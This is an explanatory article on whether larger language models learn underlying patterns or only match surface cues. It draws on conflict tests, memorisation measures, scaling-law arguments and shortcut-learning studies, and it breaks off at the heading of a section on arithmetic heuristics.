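# Whether larger language models learn deeper patterns from text or only match surface cues

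## What it means to learn a pattern rather than match a cue

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. Such models now write software and answer graduate-level science questions, and researchers disagree about what they learned in training. A model may have learned the patterns that produced the writing, such as the rules of arithmetic or the habits of a particular author. Or it may have learned which wordings tend to go with which answers, and do well because exam questions look like text it has seen. As developers have made models much larger, researchers have also disagreed about whether the larger ones learn more of the patterns or only more wordings.

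### Training in two stages

A model's input and output are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. To produce a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

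The parameters are the numbers inside that function. They set the strength of the connections between the network's units, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has, so a 7B model has seven billion. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets their values. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. The usual score is the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of log 4 and a "perplexity" of 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*,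 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the process as training a compressor. The two descriptions are equivalent because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to record.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that replies. The *LLM literacy series*, a set of explainers from the University of New Mexico, illustrates this with two versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, and a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants advice. The pretrained version simply continues the message, because that is all it was trained to do. Post-training combines further training on chosen examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It changes both what a model will attempt and what it can do. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief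 science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. During both stages, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which let researchers run the same test on one model at many points in its training.

### A sequence and a subtraction

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt whose solved problems fit two patterns. A shortened version has three solved problems, 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by an unsolved one, 68 − 60. The answers run 1, 2, 3, so a model that continues the sequence answers 4, while a model that does the arithmetic answers 8. One of the solved problems is an addition, so the arithmetic rule is to calculate whatever is written, not always to subtract. The full test has 32 solved problems, which makes 33 the next number in the sequence. The researchers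 compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, so a model cannot fail merely by rambling.

The arithmetic in this prompt is a latent regularity, which is a pattern that many texts follow but need not state. Receipts and football tables, for example, obey the rules of subtraction without explaining them. Other latent regularities can be much looser. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of short biographies, which tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Inferring that a document is a biography helps a model predict its next word.

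The run of 1, 2, 3 is a surface cue, a feature of the wording or format that often appears with an answer but doesn't make it correct. Cue-matching means answering based on such features. It becomes visible when the cue and the pattern lead to different answers and the model gives the one that fits the cue. A test item designed so that the two lead to different answers is a conflict test.

Counting upwards is itself a perfectly real pattern, of course, and numbered lists are full of it. What makes it a cue here is only that the question asks for something else. Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the parameters, helps to show why the prompt is a fair trap. They treat the model as weighing the possible "concepts" that could have produced the text so far:

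$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

Each concept implies a prediction, which is weighted by how likely the concept is given the prompt. The two candidate concepts here, "count upwards" and "do the arithmetic", both fit all three solved problems exactly, so the examples favour neither, and the choice depends on how much weight pretraining gave to each. The derivation assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the text comes from a simple statistical process, so it is more a way of thinking about the prompt than a description of a real network.

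Memorisation is producing an answer because that text, or a near copy, was in the training data, as when a model reproduces the line "68 − 60 = 8" from a page it was trained on. Generalisation is being right on cases that neither memorised text nor a surface cue would settle. An answer of 8 does not yet meet that standard. It rules out the counting sequence, but somebody has surely written down 68 − 60 before, so the model could have memorised the answer.

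### Four routes to a correct answer

Suppose the last problem had been 68 − 64. The answer is 4 and the sequence also gives 4, so an examiner would learn almost nothing from a correct reply. At least four routes lead to it: a stored copy of the sum, the cue, a partial rule that works on some problems, and the full rule. The examiner can tell these routes apart only by changing the last problem. In the table below, the three solved problems are unchanged, and the stored copies cover the common two-digit sums. The partial rule, invented for this illustration, is to subtract the last digits and ignore the rest.

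| Route | 68 − 64 | 68 − 60 | 68 − 40 | 70,368 − 70,341 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | 4 | 8 | 28 | nothing stored |
| Cue (next in the sequence) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Partial rule (last digits only) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Full rule | 4 | 8 | 28 | 27 |

The conflict item in the second column rules out only cue-matching, since the other three routes also pass it. Detecting the partial rule requires an item with a larger answer, and detecting the stored copy requires an unusual pair of numbers. Even the last column rules out only the alternatives listed, since some other partial rule might also give 27.

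Partial rules are common in practice. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four pretrained models solved arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68, looking only at problems the models got right. They found many individual units that each responded to a rough numerical pattern, rather than a single procedure like the one children learn or a table of stored answers. One unit became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Enough of these units together gave 158 the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". In one of the models, about 200 units in each of the middle and late layers, some 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the correct answers.

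A model can also learn only part of a rule. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models on *a* − *b*. Most did well when *a* was the larger number and very badly when it was the smaller. When the answer was negative, OLMo-2-13B was right on 3.7% of the problems, but on 95.6% if missing minus signs were ignored. It usually got the size of the difference right but left out the sign. In three of the other models, a simple classifier reading the network's internal activity could tell with at least 99% accuracy whether the result should be negative. So a wrong answer doesn't settle whether a model has learned a pattern either, because these models had information about the sign that they did not use when they wrote the answer.

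It is hard to tell whether a model is reproducing a stored copy of its training text. A model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may be repeating a sentence from its training data, but Tiwari and colleagues point out that "John Doe" is such a common placeholder that the model might well produce it without having seen that sentence. The strict test is to train the model twice, with and without the text, and see whether the completion depends on it. This takes a great deal of computation. For a trial on just 50 passages, the researchers had to train a separate small model for each one. Their substitute, which needs less computation, compares how probable an ending is after its own opening with how probable it is after openings drawn at random from the training data. For the largest models they tried, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that older methods classified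 as memorised did not count as memorised under this comparison. Other tests can miss memorisation. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes how a model can patch an answer together from several near-duplicates, which a search of the training data for an exact match would miss.

### Larger is not the same as newer

Well-chosen test items can help show whether a given model generalises. Testing whether larger models generalise more requires models that differ in parameter count and little else, which in practice means models from one developer trained on the same data with the same method. Whether newer models generalise more is a separate question, because a new release may differ from the last in size, data, training method or all three.

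People often run these together. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, for the best move in familiar chess positions and in positions with pieces scattered at random. The newer models played better, with much smaller gains on the scattered positions. That is useful evidence about newer models, but it cannot say what extra parameters contributed. (The study also uses "memorisation" more broadly than here, for accuracy on any familiar kind of position, however the model arrived at the move.)

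Model size alone does not explain the subtraction results. On problems with a negative answer, the pretrained Llama-3 fell from 8.1% correct at 8 billion parameters to 0.2% at 70 billion, while the pretrained Qwen3 rose from 4.4% at 8 billion to 64.4% at 14 billion. The post-trained version of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 99.9%. That comparison is not quite clean, because the post-trained models could write up to 500 tokens before their answers were checked and the pretrained ones only 20. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from post-training data with many such subtractions, and they found some in OLMo-2's public post-training data.

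A newer model can even be smaller than an older one. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, which passes on much of the larger model's ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Computing depends on how much text the model processes as well as on its size, but the estimate still makes it unsafe to infer a model's size from its release date.

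### Where the three views part

One view holds that larger models learn deeper patterns because a rule behind a million texts improves far more predictions than a stored copy of one text, and a larger network has room for subtler rules. Xie and colleagues found a hint of this in a small artificial dataset, where models with more parameters were better at in-context learning even when their pretraining loss was the same.

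Sceptics accept that larger models score higher, but they attribute this to more cues, stored text and partial rules. *Beyond the Black Box* summarises work suggesting that memorisation does grow with model size. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same bag of heuristics in a 70-billion-parameter model as in one with 8 billion.

Others think that both kinds of computation are present and compete for a limited number of parameters. Wen and colleagues hold this view because they saw models switch between the sequence and the arithmetic from one checkpoint to the next. Classical learning theory, by contrast, treated memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. More recent mathematical work, cited in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), shows that a single network can store facts and generalise a rule at the same time.

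These views make different predictions on four points. On a conflict test, larger models should follow the pattern more often if they have learned it more deeply, and should keep following the cue if they have learned only cues. If the pattern and the cue compete, the result should depend on which checkpoint the researcher tests.

Another question is whether models learn rules that no training text states. Wen and colleagues train a model on the inputs and outputs of a function with a made-up name, then ask it what the function does, with none of those examples in the prompt. Success at this is called out-of-context reasoning, and it is hard to explain if models only match surface cues, because there is no earlier statement of the rule to copy.

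The views also differ over which training texts an answer depends on. Researchers estimate this with influence functions, which approximate how an answer would change if one training text had more weight. If a model matches cues, the influential texts should share the question's wording. If it has learned the pattern, they should include texts that use the same method in different words.

Finally, gains between versions may come from more parameters, better data, more post-training, a greater willingness to attempt an answer, or contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent improvements increasingly to post-training and extra computing at the time of use, and less to size alone. It notes that most leading developers publish little about how they build their models, so outsiders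 can seldom check which of these factors changed.

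## The view that larger models learn deeper patterns

People who hold this view argue from the fact that pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text. People write that text, and rules and events shape what they write. A model can predict some of it from stored phrases and common wordings, but the most efficient way to predict the rest is to model the people, rules and events behind it. A larger model can model these in more detail, so it should rely more on underlying patterns and less on surface cues.

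### Predicting text by modelling its source

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Ilya Sutskever*, an early 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that a model trained to predict text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that a model can't be good at predicting a token unless it grasps "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The statistics of text depend on the thoughts, feelings and habits of the people who write it, so a model that compresses those statistics well enough must capture something about those people. In *Inside OpenAI* (2023), a Stanford eCorner talk, he called accurate prediction the way to operationalise understanding, which makes understanding a matter of degree.

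*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, develops the argument in more detail. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning letter frequencies lowers that to about 5 bits, spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and associations between words to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, even important improvements barely change the figure. Always picking the right pronoun for someone called Janelle, instead of guessing, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of the fact that someone in a story died ten sentences ago lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. People score about 0.7 bits. Gwern calls the last bits the "deepest" and thinks that most of what we call intelligence lies in the small gap between a good model and a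 person.

Gwern estimates that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so early in training it memorises sums instead of learning the procedure. But tables grow quickly as the numbers get longer. A table of every subtraction between two-digit numbers has 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, while one for five-digit numbers has 8.1 billion, more than a 7B model has parameters. The rule for subtracting column by column hardly changes, so with enough varied text it becomes the smaller solution. A network can also replace the table with something other than the rule, such as the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, which is much smaller than a table.

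Sutskever later put the argument in terms of compression, in an August 2023 talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. Suppose a program *C* compresses two files, *X* and *Y*. If it is a good compressor, joining the files first should never make the result longer:

$$|C(X \text{ and } Y \text{ together})| \le |C(X)| + |C(Y)|$$

Any saving comes from structure the files share. If one file is in English and the other in French, a weak compressor may find only the names and numerals they have in common, while a better one could use the grammar and meaning that both languages express. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. No computer can find that program in general, but Sutskever suggests that pretraining is a practical substitute, because adjusting a network's parameters amounts to searching through the programs the network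 can run. A larger network can run longer programs. If *X* is the web and *Y* is a set of exam questions, a better compressor of the web should also do better on the exam.

A learner with limited computing power may do best by learning something other than the process that made the data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would run the rules. A limited observer does better to learn the shapes that emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they interact. Those shapes are real regularities, even though nobody wrote them into the rules. So "modelling what produced the text" may often mean learning useful regularities of this kind. The researchers propose a measure of how much structure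 a limited learner extracts, called epiplexity, and stress that a high value doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task.

The data also has to contain hidden structure. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) tested this by training identical networks on two artificial bodies of text with similar word frequencies and short-range patterns. One was generated by a grammar with nested documents, sentences and phrases. In the other, each word depended only on the few before it. Only the network trained on the nested text developed induction heads, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies what came next. By about 4,000 training steps, this network had learned which words the grammar allowed next. The induction heads appeared at about 6,000 steps, around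 the time its internal activity began to reflect the nested structure of the sentences. The network therefore learned shallow structure before deep structure as it trained, but this result does not compare networks of different sizes.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that scaling keeps improving models only if the data has almost endless complexity that a model can still learn. If the data is too simple, a model learns all of it and extra size doesn't help.

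Gwern acknowledged a gap in the argument. A model with a low enough loss would have to understand its text, but training may never reach that loss. Training might need more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns forever. Gwern had found the argument "logically impeccable" but never convincing until GPT-3 kept improving with size.

### A limit on overfitting

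Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give part of this view a formal version. They ask how much worse a model can do on new text than on its training text. The difference measures overfitting, which is learning quirks of the training text that do not recur elsewhere. They study models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computing. With high probability, a slightly simplified copy of the model satisfies

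$$\text{loss on new text} \le \text{training loss} + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + Q$$

$$C \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \log 2$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *b* the number of bits used to store each parameter after rounding, and *V* the number of possible tokens. *C* is roughly the size of the stored model divided by the amount of text it learned from. Σ measures how unevenly the loss varies from token to token. *Q* is the loss that rounding adds, and √(2*C*) is the amount added by making sure the model never gives any token a probability near zero.

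With 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per parameter, *C* is about 1/9. The training loss is around 2, and the terms after it add up to about 1.8. The guarantee is therefore loose, but still much better than random guessing, which would score about 11. As models grow, *N*/*D* stays fixed while Σ and *Q* shrink. The researchers measured this decline in Pythia, a family of openly available models trained on the same public data, but left out the largest model, at 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed. However, the two biggest terms, *C* log *V* and √(2*C*), don't shrink in this version.

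Their second argument deals with those terms by estimating how much information a model has taken from its data. If the model predicts a kind of text better than it did early in training, it has learned something about that text. Adding up the drop in loss over all of training gives an upper limit on the information in the model. For Pythia, that limit grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model with 100 times the parameters, trained on 100 times the text, would hold at most about ten times the information, or a tenth as much per token. For the models they measured, counting parameters still gives a tighter limit. They estimate that the new limit becomes the tighter one only at 20 billion parameters or more.

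The result is only limited evidence that larger models learn deeper patterns, because "generalise" here means doing about as well on new text from the same source as on the training text, which is weaker than the definition used so far. A surface cue that often goes with an answer in the training text will usually do so in new text from the same source, so a model that only matched cues could satisfy the bound. The result is more direct evidence against large-scale memorisation, since it implies that larger models can store a shrinking share of their training text, though the total can still grow. The researchers also acknowledge that they infer the low information content from the shape of the loss curve and do not explain why the curve has that shape.

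### Why a small model misses rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a mechanism. They begin with a standard formula for pretraining loss, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L*₀ is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. More data shrinks only the third term, so a model of a given size cannot get its loss below *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α, however much text it is trained on.

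Huang and colleagues take *α* to be about 0.46, so a model with ten times the parameters has a second term about 2.9 times smaller. If the small model's second term is 1, the larger model's is 0.35, and the larger model beats the small one's floor as long as its own shortage of data adds less than 0.65 to its loss. Estimates of *α* vary. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives about 0.34, which would make the larger model's term 0.46, but the conclusion is the same for any positive value. Huang and colleagues treat this argument only as motivation, because the formula may not hold as the amount of data grows without limit. The formula also doesn't show which part of the data the small model misses.

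To find out, they trained small artificial networks on a mixture of up to 32 tasks. Each task asks the network to calculate a target from several features of its input. The strength of a feature is the amount of the target that it accounts for. All the tasks share the network's internal units, and each unit has room for one feature, so the number of units (the network's width) limits how many features it can keep. The researchers proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility:

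$$\text{utility} = \text{task frequency} \times \text{feature strength}$$

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and each has five features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The top of the ranking looks like this:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
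| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |
| 7 | Rare task, second | 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.013 |

A network with room for four features uses all of them on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature, which removes about 68% of the error on that task. The smaller network could easily represent that feature, but it reduces the total loss more by refining its answers on the common task. Raising the rare task's share from 5% to 6% would be enough for the smaller network to learn the feature, which would then rank fourth by how much it reduces the loss (0.060, against 0.94 × 1/16 = 0.059 for the common task's fourth feature).

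*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a forerunner of this rule. It treats a model's knowledge as separate chunks and says that the model learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, the loss does too. Huang and colleagues also explain how training keeps the model from learning the rare chunks.

Training adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples, and most batches contain mainly common tasks. How hard those tasks pull on the shared units depends on how much of them the network has still to learn:

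$$\text{pull of the common tasks} \le 2\sqrt{\lambda\,\delta}$$

Here *δ* is the part of the common tasks that the network does not yet capture, and *λ* is the utility of their strongest feature. A wide network can get *δ* close to zero. The common tasks then barely change its parameters, so some of what it learned from a rare example can last until the next such example. In a narrow network *δ* stays large, so the common tasks keep changing its parameters.

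The simplest case has one unit and two tasks. A rare example turns the unit slightly towards the rare task, and each common example turns it back. After *G* common examples in a row, about *e*^(−2*ηG*) of the turn remains, where *η* is the size of each training step. With *η* = 0.01, 100 common examples leave about 14% of it. Learning from the next rare example then starts almost from scratch, which the researchers call an update-and-forget loop.

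They checked this by changing how the examples of a rare task were spaced while keeping the task's overall frequency the same. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving. In the main experiment, wide networks learned tasks that made up as little as 0.25% of the data. Narrow networks did not catch up even when trained ten times longer, for a million steps.

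### Rare tasks in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in language models. They trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose data and code are public, with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. All the models read the same web text in the same order, up to 210 billion tokens. The comparison therefore tests the effect of size, whereas most comparisons between released models also involve different versions. The models differed mainly in width, although the smallest also had fewer layers.

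The researchers inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. They picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, followed by a third token that indicates whether the first has the smaller value. In modular addition, the third token's value is the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The training text never states the values. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers held out half for testing, so a model that had only stored its training pairs would fail on the rest.

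They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a full run of about 50,000 batches contains roughly 5,000 examples, enough to include each training pair once. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and did well on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs. On modular addition, "grokking" occurred only in larger models that were given the task fairly often. Grokking is a late jump in accuracy on new examples, after a model has memorised its training examples.

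The effect of model size depended on how often comparison examples appeared. With 10 to 100 of them per batch, models of different sizes that had the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the comparison task, though larger models got there sooner. At one example per batch, this was no longer true. The smaller models levelled off one after another, while the larger ones kept improving and did better for the same amount of computing. So the claim that small models miss something permanently, rather than just needing more training, depends on the results for rare examples.

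The researchers also looked inside the models and, for the comparison task, found a single direction in one model's internal activity that encoded the secret order of the tokens. When they replaced one token's position along that direction with another's, the model's answer changed as expected from the order in 96% of cases. This is good evidence that the model used the order to answer.

The researchers also found interference from ordinary text. They measured how closely each training update pointed in the direction that would most improve the comparison task, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text alone averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch, so they constantly disturbed the relevant units at random. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they scored almost exactly zero. Loss was also higher when 100 examples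 appeared every 100 batches than when one appeared in every batch, although the total was the same.

On this view, memorisation helps a model generalise, although the two are usually contrasted. The model has to keep some trace of individual examples long enough to find what they have in common, and larger models keep those traces for longer.

### More tasks or deeper ones

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that larger models learn deeper patterns, because a rare task need not be a deep one. The birthplace of an obscure footballer and a proof that uses an unusual trick are both rare in text, but only the proof requires reasoning. Gwern's argument assumes that the last bits a model learns are the deep ones, but many of them may be trivia.

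The utility rule makes this worse because a feature's utilities add up across all the tasks that share it. A shared feature therefore moves up the ranking, and even a small network learns it early. A pattern behind a million texts, which is the sort people usually mean by a deep pattern, would rank near the top. Extra size adds features from the bottom of the ranking, which matter least to the total loss.

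Huang and colleagues' results on complexity answer the objection only in part. They measure a task's complexity by how many features it takes to account for most of the target. If the rare task in the example above had the same total strength spread equally over its five features, each would have a utility of about 0.015, and a network with room for five features would learn nothing about the task. In their artificial networks, they varied the number of features needed to cover 90% of a task's target from 2 to 12. Frequency alone no longer predicted what a network learned first, but utility still did. This supports the claim that larger networks learn tasks that are more complex by this measure. However, the rarest task was always the most complex one in these runs, so they don't show the effect of complexity on its own.

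The bigger problem is that the features are independent of one another, so a task with 12 of them is longer than a task with 2 but no deeper. In column subtraction, by contrast, a borrow in one column changes the next, and the events in a detective novel's plot also depend on one another. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* distinguishes representing many concepts from working out how they interact to determine the next token, and argues that a model's size can limit both. Huang and colleagues' theory covers only the first, since once their artificial network has the right features, a simple formula gives the best way to use them. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* mentions a rival account, in which models pack more concepts into their internal activity than it has dimensions. That account is also about how many concepts a model can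 hold.

The researchers varied only frequency in the language models, because they found the complexity of a natural task too hard to define. Still, only one of the two invented tasks can be solved by counting single-token cues. A model could solve the comparison task by tallying how often the "true" label follows each token in first place, because those tallies reveal the secret order. Such tallies don't help with modular addition, because all 100 answers are equally likely until the model combines the first token with the second. Larger models got unseen sums right when smaller ones trained on the same examples did not, so the difference between them was more than a longer list of facts or single-word cues.

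That is the best reply to the objection in this work, but it comes from one artificial task in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers did not test larger models or ones trained for unusually long on their data, and they present their account as only part of the explanation for why size helps. They also suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than adding parameters. Evidence that larger models learn deeper patterns from ordinary writing has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of which training texts influence an answer and whether fine-tuned models can infer rules not stated in their examples.

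## The view that larger models only match more cues

The argument that larger models do better because they have more cues, stored text and partial rules began with much smaller systems, which had done well on a standard test for the wrong reason.

### Word overlap and other shortcuts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although both contain the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "implied" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. To test this, they wrote a conflict test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer on half of the pairs.

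They trained four models, including BERT, one of the best at the time, on a standard collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. All four scored well on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, the models were almost always right when overlap pointed to the correct answer. When it pointed to the wrong answer, most of their scores were below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer.

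The training data helps to explain this. When the hypothesis used only words from the premise, 2,158 of MNLI's training pairs fitted the overlap cue and 261 contradicted it, so the cue alone was right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by also answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. If this second cue causes no errors elsewhere, the two together are right about 95% of the time, and neither involves working out who did what to whom. The models did better after the researchers added HANS-like pairs to the training data, but they may have learned either the grammar or the templates.

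Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes moved. It had learned the positions, and nothing in the training pictures showed that shape mattered. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, just as a larger collection of cow photographs would still mostly show cows on grass.

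Geirhos and colleagues partly blame the kind of training for the reliance on surface cues. A network that only has to choose between two labels can use any feature that separates them and ignore everything else about a star or a cow. Pretraining is more demanding, because the model has to predict every word of a text, and no single cue is enough for that. So sceptics need a further argument to apply the HANS findings to large language models.

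### Why falling error does not show depth

They argue that pretraining loss is an average over billions of predictions, so anything that improves some of those predictions lowers it. Learning a rule lowers the loss, but so does storing a phrase or adding an exception to an existing cue. In MNLI, the negation cue halves the errors left by the overlap cue without bringing the model any closer to learning grammar. A larger model can store more of these phrases and exceptions, so its loss would keep falling even if it never learned a rule. A smooth loss curve isn't evidence of rule learning either. Michaud and colleagues derived one by assuming that a model learns chunks of knowledge in order of how often they are used, and the derivation works just as well if the chunks are exceptions.

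In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to words in ordinary sentences that were not in the training data. They then tried to predict those probabilities from how common each word is, how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it, and its *n*-gram probability, which reflects how often it followed the same few words in the training text (an *n*-gram is a run of *n* words). These simple cues accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. As training went on, the models' predictions came to resemble those of longer and longer *n*-grams.

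This is weaker evidence against deeper learning than it looks. Phrases are common partly because of grammar and facts about the world, so any good predictor will agree with phrase counts most of the time. The abilities that Gwern cared about, such as remembering that a character died ten sentences ago, barely affect the average and could easily fit in the remaining 2%. The effect of size is also evidence against the sceptics' view. The larger models' predictions moved further away from those of short *n*-grams, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that smaller models may depend on short phrases because they lack the capacity to learn more complex relations between words.

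### Accuracy that follows familiarity

McCoy later looked for cues in much larger models, using tasks where probability should make no difference. The rule "move each letter back 12 places in the alphabet" works on any message, likely or unlikely. A model that applies it should be equally accurate on both. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them as mechanical as this one. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for predicting each word from the words before it.)

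| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message by shifting 13 places | The input | 21% | 11% |

Ciphers that shift letters by 13 places appear over 100 times more often in internet text than ciphers that shift them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher. Given the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead.

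Newer models do better on tests like these, but the cue still affects them. A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. On the original tasks, o1 was about as good at the rare versions as at the common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. But its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

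The gap between common and rare tasks doesn't help choose between the views, because Huang and colleagues' account also predicts that models learn rare tasks late or not at all. The effect of the answer's probability is better evidence, since the task stays the same. Even so, GPT-4 correctly reversed 53% of the improbable word lists. It must have had some method of reversing a list, because no surface cue would supply an answer that is itself an unlikely string of words. A model that combined an unreliable rule with a preference for likely text would produce the same pattern of errors. These experiments are therefore good evidence that models use cues, but not that they use only cues. They also compare model versions, so they can't show what size contributed.

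### Arithmetic by many small rules

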